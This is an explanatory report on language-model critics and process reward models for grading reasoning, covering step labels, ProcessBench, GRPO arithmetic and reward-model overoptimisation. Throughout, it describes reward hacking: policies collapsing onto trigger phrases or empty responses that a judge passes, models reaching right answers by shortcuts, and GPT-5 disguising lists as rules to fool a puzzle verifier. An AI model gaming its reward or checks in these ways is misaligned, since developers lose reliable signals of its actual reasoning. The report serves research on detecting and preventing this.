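# Language models as critics of reasoning: rewarding process or style instead of final answers, and how the reward is gamed

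## What a critic of reasoning scores, and how its score trains a model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict text that people have written. Many then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, some procedure gives each response a numerical score called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes higher-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, a script has often determined the reward by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the program against tests. Alternatively, a second language model can read the response and score its reasoning, its style or how well it meets a list of requirements. Researchers call this second model a judge, a grader, a verifier or a reward model. This report uses *critic* for all of these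 and *policy* for the model being trained.

### One problem, two solutions

Critics of reasoning read a chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. Take a school that orders 7 boxes of 12 pens, sends back 9 pens and divides the rest equally among 5 classes. Each class should get 15. Suppose a policy produces these two solutions:

| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
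| Pens ordered | 7 × 12 = 82 (wrong) | 7 × 12 = 84 (right) |
| Pens kept | 82 − 9 = 75 (wrong) | 84 − 9 = 75 (right) |
| Pens per class | 75 ÷ 5 = 15 (right) | 75 ÷ 5 = 16 (wrong) |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 |
| Share of steps right | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Solution A's first result is 2 too low, but a second error cancels the first by treating 82 − 9 as 75 instead of 73. Solution B's only error is in the last division.

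An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Training on it makes the whole of A more likely, including its mistakes, and the whole of B less likely. A process reward depends on the quality of the reasoning, often judged step by step. If the reward is the share of correct steps, B scores higher than A. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) instead multiplies the critic's probabilities that each step is correct, so a good critic would give both solutions a score near zero.

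Whether the answer check is wrong about A depends on what the developer wants to check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, notes that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the target is valid reasoning, but not if the target is the answer.

There are two main reasons to replace answer checking with a critic. First, an outcome reward gives only one bit per solution. If a thirty-step solution ends in the wrong number, that bit does not show which step failed, but marking each step does. Second, many tasks, such as writing a proof, a story or medical advice, have no final answer that can be checked against a key. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give this lack of reference answers as a main motive for learned critics.

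Answer-checking scripts mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, whereas critics tend to accept wrong answers. In a comparison by Cai and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct solutions to 500 competition problems and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of the correct solutions and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

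### What the critic marks, and where it comes from

A critic may score individual steps, in which case it is usually called a process reward model. It may also grade a whole argument, judge style (tone, personality, ease of reading), or apply a rubric, a written list of criteria, to the finished text.

Independently of that choice, a developer can train the critic on labels or only prompt it. Some labels mark each solution or step as right or wrong, and the critic learns to predict the mark. Others record which of two responses a person preferred. The standard model for such comparisons sets the probability that response *a* beats response *b* to σ(s(*a*) − s(*b*)), where s is the critic's score and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, not on their absolute level. A prompted critic needs no labels.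 The developer gives an existing model the response and some instructions, and the model returns a grade. The model's existing preferences then affect the reward along with its judgement.

Some critics output only a number, while others write a critique first. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the second design, the score is often the probability the critic assigns to "yes" rather than "no" after writing its critique. Liu and colleagues find that critics that write critiques typically outperform those that output only a number and are built on the same base model, especially at picking among finished solutions, but they are slower to run.

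### Choosing with the score, or training on it

Best-of-N selection uses a critic without changing the policy. The policy writes N solutions, the critic scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues tested their critics only in this way, with a fixed model writing the solutions. On 234 questions from recent American science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the step critic picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time. A critic trained on final answers did so 63.8% of the time, and taking the most common answer was correct 61.3% of the time. The two critics were trained on different data, so the gap between them is not all due to marking steps. A poor critic used for selection can at worst pick a bad solution from those the policy would have written anyway.

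In reinforcement learning the score changes what the policy writes, and the good record of step critics becomes less certain. Liu and colleagues report that outcome rewards can beat them in this setting and that step critics may suffer severe reward hacking. To see how, it helps to have the arithmetic of a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments, and the critic scores each. The advantage of response *i*, which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers its probability, is

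Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The full objective also limits the size of each update and penalises the policy for drifting far from a reference model.

A critic that rewards polish might give four responses to the same problem scores with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.224.

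| Response | Final answer | Critic's score | Advantage from the critic | Advantage from an answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished and confident | wrong | 0.9 | +1.34 | −1 |
| Tidy | right | 0.7 | +0.45 | +1 |
| Terse | right | 0.5 | −0.45 | +1 |
| Muddled | wrong | 0.3 | −1.34 | −1 |

The polished wrong answer gets the strongest push upwards in the group, and the update makes a correct but terse solution less likely. In the basic version every token of a response gets the same advantage, so the false step in the polished response gains as much as its layout does. (*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for step scores, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps still to come.)

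Dividing by the standard deviation can turn small score differences into large advantages. If the four scores were 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, the top response would have an advantage of +1.41, more than the polished response above, despite leading the next response by only 0.01. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same bias for answer checks, where questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong receive extra weight. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

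When every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. With an answer check, this happens whenever every response is wrong. A critic can still rank the wrong responses, which is one reason to use one, but the ranking then depends only on the critic's preferences.

### True quality, bias and noise

The number that training maximises is a proxy reward: it stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a critic's score into three parts:

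score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the part of the critic's score that comes from features of the text unrelated to quality, such as length, flattery or a particular opening. Noise is the part that no feature of the text predicts. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when average bias rises over training while average true quality stays flat or falls.

Suppose the polished wrong answer's score of 0.9 consists of 0.3 for quality, 0.5 for a confident textbook layout and 0.1 from random noise. The next time the policy writes something similar, the noise is as likely to be −0.1, so it averages out over thousands of responses, while the layout adds 0.5 every time. GRPO can't separate that bonus from the score for quality, so its update raises the probability of the layout just as it would raise the probability of good reasoning.

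The effect of purely random errors on a right-or-wrong reward can be calculated. If a critic accepts wrong answers at random with probability *a* and rejects right ones with probability *b*, a right answer earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, a difference of 1 − *a* − *b*. With both error rates at 20%, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6, which is a weaker signal in the same direction. Experiments are largely consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lv and colleagues in which a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But in the same work Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, which the formula does not predict.

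Systematic errors in a checker can harm training more than random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted faults in an otherwise perfect checker. Random faults mostly delayed learning. So did a fault that rejected correct answers in a common format, because the model soon stopped using that format. Faults that accepted wrong answers did more damage. In one run the checker passed any response containing the word "Certainly", and in another any response containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi's figures for the experiment, the model ended with 85.6% of the sums right when trained with no planted fault, 64.3% in the "Certainly" run and 0.6% in the "python" run.

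The two words had different effects because they tend to appear in different kinds of response. A policy that opens with "Certainly" can still do the sum correctly, and it stops improving only because every response already earns the full reward. The policy rewarded for "python" began to write code and then to invent the code's output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the true advantage of all the responses that contain a trigger. Triggers that were common at the start and appeared in worse-than-average answers led to collapse. Rare triggers that appeared in such answers faded, because the policy produced them too seldom to reinforce them and the true part of the reward worked against them.

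These faults were planted in a script, but language-model critics have faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that tended to accept stock openings. After the run, 94% of the policy's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". In experiments by Li and colleagues, five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge passed.

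### Why good accuracy on ordinary text is not enough

Developers usually test a critic on a fixed collection of responses. A critic that errs on one response in a thousand, always because of the same odd phrase, has a measured accuracy of 99.9%. If the policy learns to write that phrase every time, the critic's marks become worthless, even though the critic has not changed. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, one checker that passed near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. They also cite a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which language-model checkers were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed dataset, but were easier to hack, and training with them produced worse models.

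Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of the effect. Since human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy critics on its labels for pairs of responses, then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score. An evaluator kept out of training in this way is a reference judge. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing, under both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original, the gold score under selection followed *d*(α − β*d*), which peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Larger proxies and more labels made the decline smaller.

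Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to the critic's failure on unfamiliar text. For example, longer answers may always be better in the responses a critic learns from. The critic then learns to reward length, and optimisation produces answers far longer than any of those, where the rule no longer holds. This explanation fits the curves, though they did not isolate it by experiment. Noise alone would not produce the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, choosing a higher proxy score would still yield a higher gold score on average, though by less than the proxy score suggests. The gold judge was itself a model, so the study leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

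Adding labels improves results only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the maximum achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the permitted divergence, whichever is smaller. By that formula, when the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, going from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by about a quarter. Optimising past that maximum risks lowering the true score.

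The other remedy is to keep correcting the reward as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* retrains its critic on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data. Egashira and colleagues brought back a perfect checker at intervals, which is possible only where answers can be checked. Using it on one step in ten was mostly enough where learning had stalled, but the "python" run still collapsed at that rate and needed it every second step. In most cases the policy kept its trigger but also learned to do the sums correctly.

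## Marking each step right or wrong: human labels, automatic labels and how far they agree

People marked the steps right or wrong in the first large datasets for training step critics. This was slow and expensive, so researchers found ways to automate it. The automatic marks measure something slightly different from the human ones.

### The first two experiments

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison between supervising final answers and supervising reasoning. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems a model answers wrongly. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose written reasoning contains at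 least one wrong step. Human raters estimated trace error from 200 correctly answered problems per model.

One model learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, so every step of those solutions served as a target. Another saw only five worked examples and then learned from those of its own attempts that reached the right answer. At test time each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote on the final answer or a critic chose among them.

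The team trained two critics. For the answer-trained critic, every step of a solution counted as right if the final answer was right, and as wrong otherwise. For the step-trained critic, annotators compared 1,560 solutions with reference solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. The steps before the mistake counted as right, and the mistake and everything after it counted as wrong.

| How the model learned | What chose among its solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
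|---|---|---|---|
| From its own right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From its own right answers | Answer-trained critic | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From human-written solutions | Answer-trained critic | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From human-written solutions | Step-trained critic | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, the two models had nearly the same final-answer error, but the one trained on final answers alone made reasoning errors more often on the problems it got right. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", multiplied by 2 and gave the correct answer, 12.

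The trace figures are rough because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% is the average of 7.9%, the rate if both raters had to report an error, and 31.7%, the rate if one was enough. For the imitating model, the two rates were 4.8% and 18.0%.

Both critics cut the imitating model's trace error to below 5%, although the answer-trained critic was given no step labels. Its predictions for individual steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the kind of final-answer label it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally, so the critic learned the easier task. They warn that this may hold only where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

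Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected far more labels and used harder problems, taken from a competition mathematics dataset called MATH. Their labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The team deliberately showed them solutions that the current critic scored highly but that reached a wrong final answer, and retrained the critic several times during the labelling. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

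In the main test, a model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The step critic picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a critic trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. The step critic's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. Uesato and colleagues found almost no lead on GSM8K, where the final answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with a step critic and 14.8% with an answer-trained one. GSM8K solutions are shorter, which leaves less room for a step critic to help, and their step critic learned from about a fiftieth as many labelled solutions.

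OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), described the method as "rewarding each correct step of reasoning". But Lightman and colleagues used the critic only to select solutions, so their 78.2% result is not evidence of what a model would write after training on the critic's scores.

### Marks from continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human labellers with an automatic method. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, a second model, the completer, takes the solution up to and including the step and finishes it several times. A script compares each final answer with the known one. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. The hard label is "good" if at least one does and "bad" otherwise. Wang, Li and colleagues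 used eight continuations per step and trained their main critic on the hard labels.

The school in the earlier example ordered 7 boxes of 12 pens, returned 9 pens and divided the rest among 5 classes, so the right answer is 15 pens per class. Suppose the completer writes eight continuations from some of the steps in that problem, and eight more from a correct first step in a harder problem, finding the remainder when 3¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7.

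| Step | Is it right? | Continuations with the right answer | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 12 = 84 | yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | good |
| 7 × 12 = 82 | no | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | good |
| 82 − 9 = 75 | no | 8 of 8 | 1 | good |
| 3⁶ leaves remainder 1 on division by 7 | yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | bad |

Seven continuations from "7 × 12 = 82" carry the error through to a wrong answer, but one redoes the multiplication, which is enough to give the step a good hard label. The step "82 − 9 = 75" gets a perfect score on both scales because a continuation from 75 pens only has to divide by 5. The remainder step is the right way to begin (the answer is 4), but a weak completer may get the exponents wrong every time.

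If each continuation from a step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of a good hard label from *N* continuations is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With *p* = 0.1 and *N* = 8, a step has a 57% chance of counting as good. The formula does not account for whether the step is true, so a wrong step that the completer repairs one time in ten is as likely to count as good as a sound step that it manages to finish one time in ten. Increasing the number of continuations to *N* = 16 raises the chance to 81% for both.

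Wang, Li and colleagues saw signs of this when they marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations, the hard labels agreed with the human marks 86% of the time. As they added continuations, the hard labels agreed less often, which they attributed to wrong steps being labelled good, while the soft labels kept moving closer to the human marks. The 86% figure somewhat overstates the dataset's quality, since the labels for the main critic came from a 7-billion-parameter completer with eight continuations, and the hand check covered only grade-school problems.

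The critic chose among 256 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter model to each of the same 500 MATH problems. It was right 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an answer-trained critic and 39.4% for a majority vote. It also beat a critic trained on PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of their dataset, which is four times that of PRM800K, and partly to PRM800K's human labels being for solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models in the test. They also used the critic as a reward in reinforcement learning.

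Automatic labels made large datasets possible. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) arranged the continuations in a search tree to produce over 1.5 million step annotations without human annotators. When a critic trained on these annotations weighted the votes, the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro on the 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%.

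### Finding the first wrong step

All these results measure how often the selected answer is right, which only indirectly tests whether a critic can tell a sound step from a false one. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this directly. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two collections of Olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A critic must identify the first step that contains an error or report that there is none. Later steps aren't scored, because it is debatable whether they should be called right or wrong. If a solution finds *x* = 2 when *x* is really 3, for example, the algebra that follows may be valid and still produce a wrong answer.

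Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the solutions, using reference solutions. Three had to agree on the same step. If the first three did not, a fourth and a fifth joined. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts still did not agree. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three experts had agreed only 47.8% of the time, compared with 95.9% for error-free GSM8K solutions. The benchmark therefore underrepresents cases where experts see the error in different places, and the human marks on hard problems are less certain than a single label per solution suggests.

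The score combines *a*, the share of flawed solutions in which the critic finds the right step, with *b*, the share of error-free solutions that it passes:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

A critic that passes every solution has an F1 of zero, because its *a* is zero. One critic in the Qwen team's later experiments, trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data, found the error in 4.0% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions and passed 95.0% of the error-free ones. The plain average of those two figures is 49.5, but the critic's F1 is 7.7.

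| Critic | Source of its judgement | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion parameters | continuation labels | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | prompt only | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | prompt only | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | prompt only | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

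The open step critics available at the end of 2024 did worse than good general models that were only prompted, and their scores fell more steeply as the problems got harder. Zheng and colleagues point to the continuation labels, which depend heavily on the model that wrote the solutions and are a poor guide to solutions by other models. The labels are also reliable only when wrong steps lead to wrong answers, which often doesn't happen on hard problems. Prompted models also benefit from being able to work through a solution before giving a verdict. The two highest-scoring models, QwQ and o1-mini, had been trained to reason at length.

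The size of a prompted model also matters a lot. Llama-3.1 scored 5.1 with 8 billion parameters and 52.7 with 70 billion, so a developer who wants a critic that is cheap to run cannot simply prompt a small model.

### Why selection and error-finding rank critics differently

The same team at Alibaba's Qwen group found out why the two kinds of test disagree while trying to build a better step critic. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained critics on three kinds of label: continuation labels, verdicts from a prompted 72-billion-parameter model, and the human labels in PRM800K. The first two covered the same 860,000 solutions, and the human labels covered about 264,000 samples. The team tested each critic on ProcessBench and on choosing one of eight solutions to each problem from seven mathematics and science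 tests.

| Labels | Right answers after choosing from eight | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model verdicts | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the three in opposite orders. In selection, only one percentage point separates the best from the worst, and none of them beat a plain majority vote, which scored 66.2%. In error-finding, the human labels gave much better results with less than a third of the data. Those labels were all for MATH problems, but the advantage carried over to Olympiad-level problems.

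Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by the fact that selection is judged by the final answer. In the pens problem, one solution has two false steps but the right answer, and the other has a single slip at the end and the wrong answer. A strict step critic scores both near zero and may pick either. A lenient critic that scores mostly on the last line picks the solution with the right answer and gets full credit. Selection therefore favours the lenient critic whenever a policy often reaches right answers through bad steps.

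They checked this on the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Of the 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems, a critic trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error in 1.2%, and one trained on human labels found it in 28.2%. Several published critics also gave their lowest step score to the final step, which gives the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. These critics had in practice become answer checkers, because a solution's total score depends mostly on its lowest step score.

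A verdict on a step marks it as right or wrong, while continuations estimate the chance of later success, which reinforcement learning theory calls a value. This difference affects how step scores should be combined when selecting a solution. Multiplying them makes sense if each is the probability that one step is correct. A continuation-based score already reflects every step so far and an estimate of what follows, so multiplying such scores counts the same uncertainty several times. Zhang and colleagues found that selection with critics trained on continuations worked best using only the last step's score, whereas the product or the minimum worked better for critics trained on human or model verdicts.

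To address this, they combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution for training only if the continuations and the prompted model agreed on where the first error lay. The flawed solution to the pens problem would normally be dropped, because the continuations reveal no error while a competent judge would mark one at "7 × 12 = 82". The sound first step towards the remainder of 3¹⁰⁰ would not enter the data as an error either, since the judge would mark it correct. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions were kept, and a critic trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the prompted model's verdicts.

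The team trained its final critics on a larger dataset filtered in the same way. They scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. The smaller critic did better than the prompted 72-billion-parameter model, which scored 61.2 and whose verdicts went into the critic's training data. The critics might do worse on solutions in an unfamiliar style, because they learned from solutions by Qwen models, which also wrote much of ProcessBench.

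In selection, even the large final critic barely stood out. It chose a right answer 69.3% of the time, and the team's answer-trained critic of the same size did so 68.9% of the time. On ProcessBench the two scored 78.3 and 38.9. A developer who looked only at selection would conclude that the step labels had added almost nothing. (The answer-trained critic's 38.9 is still higher than the scores of several published step critics, which fits Uesato and colleagues' finding that training on answers teaches some step checking.)

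### Step critics in 2026

The January 2025 critics remain a reference point. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) compares a new training method with other step critics on ProcessBench. The new critic beats an ordinary supervised one from the same experimental setup by 9.2%, and the Qwen critic by 4.2% on the MATH problems. The Qwen critic, which has far more step labels, still has the best overall result. A critic trained on automatically guessed labels has a very low F1. This suggests that good step labels remain hard to replace, though these results don't show the limit of what a critic can do, since o1-mini scored 87.9 from a prompt alone in 2024.

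Other benchmarks require more than locating an error. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes PRMBench, which labels each step with a type of error, and MR-Ben, which extends the task from mathematics to logic, physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code.

*PRO-Step* (2026) trains a critic to write a rationale before marking each step in question answering with retrieved documents. In this task, a step must be logically valid and supported by the retrieved passages. According to the paper, most research on step critics still concerns formal reasoning, where logic alone determines whether a step is correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites work by Kamoi and colleagues that avoids human labels by training step critics with formal verification tools, which check inferences mechanically.

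That last paper also objects to learned step critics in general. It argues that a script that compares answers is transparent and hard to fool, and that replacing it with a learned model brings back the opacity and the risk of gaming that the script had removed. It proposes instead that programs check the intermediate steps as well. The objection has force, but it assumes that answer checks are hard to game.

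### Right answers by wrong routes

A correct final answer is also a proxy if the developer wants correct reasoning. Experts found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the ProcessBench solutions with right answers for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Uesato and colleagues' warning about wrong steps that lead to right answers applies to about half the correct answers in Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The solutions came from 2024 models that were fairly weak at such problems, so the rates may differ for stronger models.

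Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied a different fault in newer models, which they call "solution hacking". The solution reaches the correct answer, but at an essential step it uses a shortcut instead of the reasoning that the problem is meant to test. A model may guess a formula and check that it fits, extend a pattern from a few cases or try numbers until one works. Checking every possible case is legitimate, but stopping at the first candidate that fits is not. A critic that marks steps could easily miss this fault, because each line of the solution may be true.

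Whether a solution counts as a hack depends on what the problem is for. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root of the product, about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until it found six primes that multiplied to the right value. They count this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory that the problem calls for. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the final check proves the answer, which is enough for someone who only wants the primes.

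The measured rates rise with difficulty, from 2.2% on common mathematics problems to 28.3% on Olympiad-level ones and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Across the frontier models in the study, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers counted as correct came from such shortcuts. Excluding those answers can change which model scores higher. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the questions correctly and Kimi K3 46.9%, but without the shortcuts GPT-5.5 falls to 38.0% and Kimi K3 to 41.7%.

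Such rates rest on the verdicts of a panel of language models, which is moderately reliable. Ren and colleagues asked experts with doctorates in mathematics, physics and chemistry to label 300 solutions, one expert to each. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. The experts marked 35.2% of the solutions as hacks and the panel marked 32.4%, but the panel caught only 61.2% of the hacks that the experts had marked. For every 100 solutions, it missed about 14 hacks and flagged about 11 solutions that the experts considered clean. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because of the misses. The false alarms nearly offset the misses, which weakens that claim, and a true rate could be higher or lower than the reported one.

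Models can avoid many of these shortcuts if told to. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the strictest instruction against hacking lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, mostly because the model declined to answer 27.3% of the questions. The share of answers that were correct and free of hacks fell much less, from 41.2% to 35.2%.

The study compared problems, instructions and models that were already trained. It did not train models under different rewards, so its measurements don't test whether training on final answers taught the models to take shortcuts. That is a natural conjecture, since such training rewards a lucky guess as much as a derivation.

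Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, ran that kind of experiment on logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains, including their cars and whether they go east. The model must produce a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car", and a script checks that the rule gives the correct direction for every train in the puzzle. An answer that just lists each train's direction, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", also passes the check. GPT-5 sometimes wrote the list in the form of a rule, under which a train goes east if it has any of several individually named cars.

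To detect these lists, Helff and colleagues gave all the trains and cars new names and checked the same output again. A real rule, such as one about red cars, still holds after the change, but a list of old names fails. The GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which developers had trained with automatic answer checks, repeatedly produced such shortcuts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which had no such training, produced none. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it used more computation, with none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

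These models differ in many ways besides their training rewards, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one base model with the Olmo 3 procedure and changed only the checker. With the original checker, a gap between the reward on the original names and the reward on the changed names opened midway through training and kept widening. With the name-changing checker, the gap stayed near zero. This shows that an imperfect answer check can teach a model to take shortcuts, at least in this kind of puzzle. A better script fixed the problem without a critic to read the reasoning. It worked because the researchers knew in advance that a correct rule cannot depend on names. For most problems in mathematics and science, nobody has such a simple test of whether an answer came from sound reasoning.

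## Step scores as the reward: what the model learns to do

A developer who wants sound reasoning could train the policy directly on a step critic's scores. DeepSeek described a way to do this with GRPO in 2024 but had given up the idea by January 2025, when it released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, with only an answer check and a rule that gave credit for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the team used no learned critic for steps or answers on reasoning problems, because policies tend to hack such critics in large-scale training. Retraining the critic to keep up would also take a lot of computing power and complicate the process. The team had tried step critics early in the project but, according to a case study in *Modeling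 Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was right. The team concluded that a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

R1-Zero's success shows that answer checks can be enough for problems with an answer key, but not that step critics inevitably fail. DeepSeek used learned critics for helpfulness and safety when it trained the final R1 on general prompts, where no script could check the reply, but it kept their influence small. It gave the helpfulness critic only the summary that follows the reasoning, and it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

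### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, put most of the blame on the formula that turns step scores into credit, rather than on the critic. In reinforcement learning the credit for an action is usually the sum of the rewards from that point on, often with later rewards discounted. Without discounting, step *t* of an *n*-step solution gets

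Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

where r is the critic's score for a step. Under this rule, every extra step with a positive score adds to the total, and a few safe steps can make up for a false one.

People who use step critics for selection often rank solutions by their lowest step score instead. Cheng and colleagues carried that idea over to training in a method called PURE. If step *w* has the lowest score, then

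Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for steps up to and including *w*, and Gₜ = 0 for steps after *w*

The steps before *w* share its score because they led to it. The steps after *w* get nothing because they can't change the minimum.

The pens problem, where the correct answer is 15 pens for each of the 5 classes, shows the difference. Solution C below is short and correct, while solution D starts with a plan but contains a multiplication error. The scores are invented, and a negative score means that the critic rates the step as wrong.

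| Step | Critic's score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: 7 × 12 = 84 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| C2: 84 − 9 = 75 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| C3: 75 ÷ 5 = 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D1: "Find how many pens the school ordered" | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.6 |
| D2: "Subtract the pens it sent back" | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| D3: "Divide the rest by the number of classes" | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
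| D4: 7 × 12 = 82, which leaves 73 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| D5: 73 ÷ 5 = 14.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The critic has scored every step sensibly, yet when the reward is the sum of the step scores, the wrong solution, D, earns 1.9 and the right one, C, earns 1.7. The planning steps get positive credit and the calculation gets negative credit, so the update pushes the policy to plan more and calculate less. If the policy stopped after D3, its total would rise to 2.7. When the reward is the lowest step score, C earns 0.5 and D earns −0.6, and adding a harmless sentence to C doesn't change its reward.

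A developer could also use only the last step's score. Every step of C would then get 0.5 and every step of D −0.2. This removes the bonus for extra steps too, but the reward no longer depends directly on the false step's score. D5 follows correctly from the wrong figure before it, so a lenient critic might pass it.

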